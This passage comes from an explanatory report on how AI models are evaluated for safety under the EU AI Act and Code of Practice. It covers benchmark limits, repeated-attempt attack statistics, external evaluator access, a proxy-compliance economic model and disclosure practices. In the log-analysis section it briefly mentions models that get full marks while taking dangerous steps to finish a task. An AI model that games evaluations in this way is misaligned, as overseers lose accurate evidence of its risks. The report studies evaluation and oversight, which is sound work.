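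The invented company at least tested people and the model together. Many evaluations test the model alone with fixed questions, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that these miss what a malicious person could achieve with the model's help over a long exchange. The paper also cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise because models become more capable, so a company can present these gains in capability as progress in safety.

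A benchmark can still show that one version of a model refuses more dangerous requests than the last, which helps engineers even if the score does not measure safety in general. It is a mistake, however, to use that score as the main reason for accepting a risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, though it can be difficult to judge whether the tests are valid.

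### Why a failed attack proves little

A model can fail a task 50 times in a row and still be capable of it. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 1 percent of them would fail 50 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. An attacker who let the same model try 300 times would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that a tight token budget can also cause the failures. It recommends reading the record of each run, which can also show when a model got full marks despite taking dangerous steps to complete its task.

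A pass also becomes less reliable over time, even if the model doesn't change. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models can complete much longer hacking tasks when they have a larger token budget. If computing becomes cheap enough for ordinary criminals to afford a larger budget than the testers used, the testers' conclusion is out of date. New software that helps models plan attacks could have the same effect. Either change could require a signatory to update its Model Report.

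Outside evaluators may be the first to find that a passing result no longer holds. Unless a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories choose the evaluators under published criteria, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. The public is more likely to learn of a failure from these evaluations than from tests before release, but only after customers already have the model.

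### How the demand for evidence changes testing

Because companies have to justify their decisions in writing, they have more reason to set the rules for judging test results before they see them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such rules. Evaluators who combine several scores into one must declare the weights beforehand and record them. A benchmark doesn't count if contamination with test questions reaches 0.40 on the framework's scale. A system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20 percent of cases gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does elsewhere. These rules make it harder to hide a dangerous result in a good average. But nobody has yet tested the framework across real deployments, and Raza and colleagues don't intend it to replace a legal conformity assessment.

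Better records also make it easier to question a result. At the bank BNP Paribas, a reviewer asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. Someone had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers behind the score. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built to solve this problem, which links each score to the test run and the model's answers. Ten people found facts about a test in 30 seconds on average with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Most of them were researchers rather than compliance staff, so the study does not show that the dashboard improves the bank's decisions.

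*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether the evaluators also tested other versions of the model and didn't report the results. Even a perfect log of one run would not contain this information.

The demand for records can also push companies towards whatever is easiest to record. The bank's dashboard uses a list of 18 technical requirements based on the Act, but current benchmarks can measure only 12 of them. Two of the others, explainability and corrigibility (whether people can correct the model), have no agreed technical definition. VERA sends those two to human reviewers, but a busier or less careful company might check only the 12 that benchmarks can score. Quériaux and colleagues also warn that the scores are "technical proxies", not legal conclusions about conformity.

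For general-purpose models, a company can document a public question set in an afternoon, while a study with 600 volunteers could take months. Annex XI accepts evaluations based on available public protocols and tools, so a compliance department may see the question set as the safer choice. The Code counters this incentive by requiring open-ended testing and methods suited to each risk. Published benchmarks often use easy methods such as convenience samples and pass rates, but there is no evidence here that the Act caused this.

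### Proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a theory of why companies might produce good paperwork and still do too little about harm. They model a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer that builds it into its business. The vendor first chooses how open to make the system to checking (*t*) and how much to do to reduce harm (*e*). The customer then chooses how closely to monitor it (*m*). Harm happens with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk if the vendor does nothing. Usable evidence emerges with probability

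*p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)

where *α* and *β* measure how much openness and monitoring help to expose problems.

A customer that can't easily switch suppliers gains little from discovering a problem, so it monitors less. The vendor expects this and makes the system just open enough to meet the minimum requirement, because more openness would cost money and expose the vendor to more penalties. The vendor then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance if the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

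In their worked example, the risk without any mitigation is 0.60:

| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is very costly, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes from the audits. In the same equations, free switching without added audits would still leave a 0.21 probability of harm, while audits of the strength assumed in the last row would remove it even if switching stayed very costly. Burnat and Davidson also recommend incident reports, which give the regulator another source of evidence, and liability for harm that doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the vendor's system.

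These numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real market. The model also assumes that an audit will expose a problem, which weak tests and limited access put in doubt. But its main condition fits the Act fairly well, since the provider controls much of the evidence that a regulator would need to penalise it. The Commission's power to run its own tests on an AI model is the closest match to the independent audit. An external evaluator is a weaker match if the provider chooses it and controls its access.

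### Why imperfect evidence can still help

In Burnat and Davidson's equations, even the minimum legal requirement for openness reduces the probability of harm, because it makes discovery a little more likely. If switching is very costly and there are no audits, the probability is 0.51 with no requirement and 0.37 with the minimum, a reduction of more than a quarter. This depends on the documents containing something a regulator can use. A company that fills its reports with general assurances would look compliant without increasing its risk of discovery.

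Specific claims are useful because other people can check them. Anthropic's August risk report estimated how much AI had accelerated its research, so METR could compare that estimate with internal data and criticise it. In the cyber example, once the company has told the AI Office that its limit is 20 points, it can't quietly raise the limit to 30 when the next model reaches 25. It could still make the change, but under the Code it would have to record how and why it changed its framework, and it would have to defend the change to an authority that can fine it for misleading answers.

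This is a good reason to require written claims even when the tests behind them are weak, but not to treat the claims as proven. A report that states the true gain could be 28 points will be more useful to the AI Office than one that gives only the reassuring average.

### What companies publish about outside tests

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. If a model counts as similarly safe to its reference model, or safer, they do not have to publish a summary.

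Most public information therefore comes from system cards, which companies publish alongside new models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that these cards frequently mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and said little about their methods. Some cards named the evaluators, and sometimes the evaluators or the companies published more detail separately. The format and content varied so much that readers could learn little about the quality of the outside tests by counting them. Some analyses that Brundage and colleagues cite found that reporting had got worse over time.

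Companies' promises about disclosure are uneven too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's then-current framework at 77 percent for transparency about evaluation results, but only 50 percent for having third parties replicate them. Anthropic had promised to publish key materials, but its framework didn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests. The scores measure what the framework promised, not what Anthropic did.

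Whether a bad result becomes public can depend on the contract between a company and its evaluator. In their paper on embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues warn about exit clauses, which let a company end the arrangement and reveal only that a review took place. If companies use these clauses after bad results, the published evaluations will make models look safer than they are. But companies can agree to better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval.

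### Evaluation rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments can demand even this much evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious-incident reporting as of 30 July 2026. It covers places that have no developer of the most advanced models, counting the EU as one jurisdiction and leaving out the United States and China.

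Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Several had set up public bodies to test models, but almost none of those bodies could act on their findings. If an evaluator in such a body showed that a model was dangerous, the evaluator would have to rely on the company or another authority to act.

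The EU's rules could still affect testing elsewhere, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) had argued that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both may be right, because a company that pays for a thorough cyber evaluation and fixes the problems it finds will probably sell the safer model worldwide, but regulators outside the EU may never see the results.
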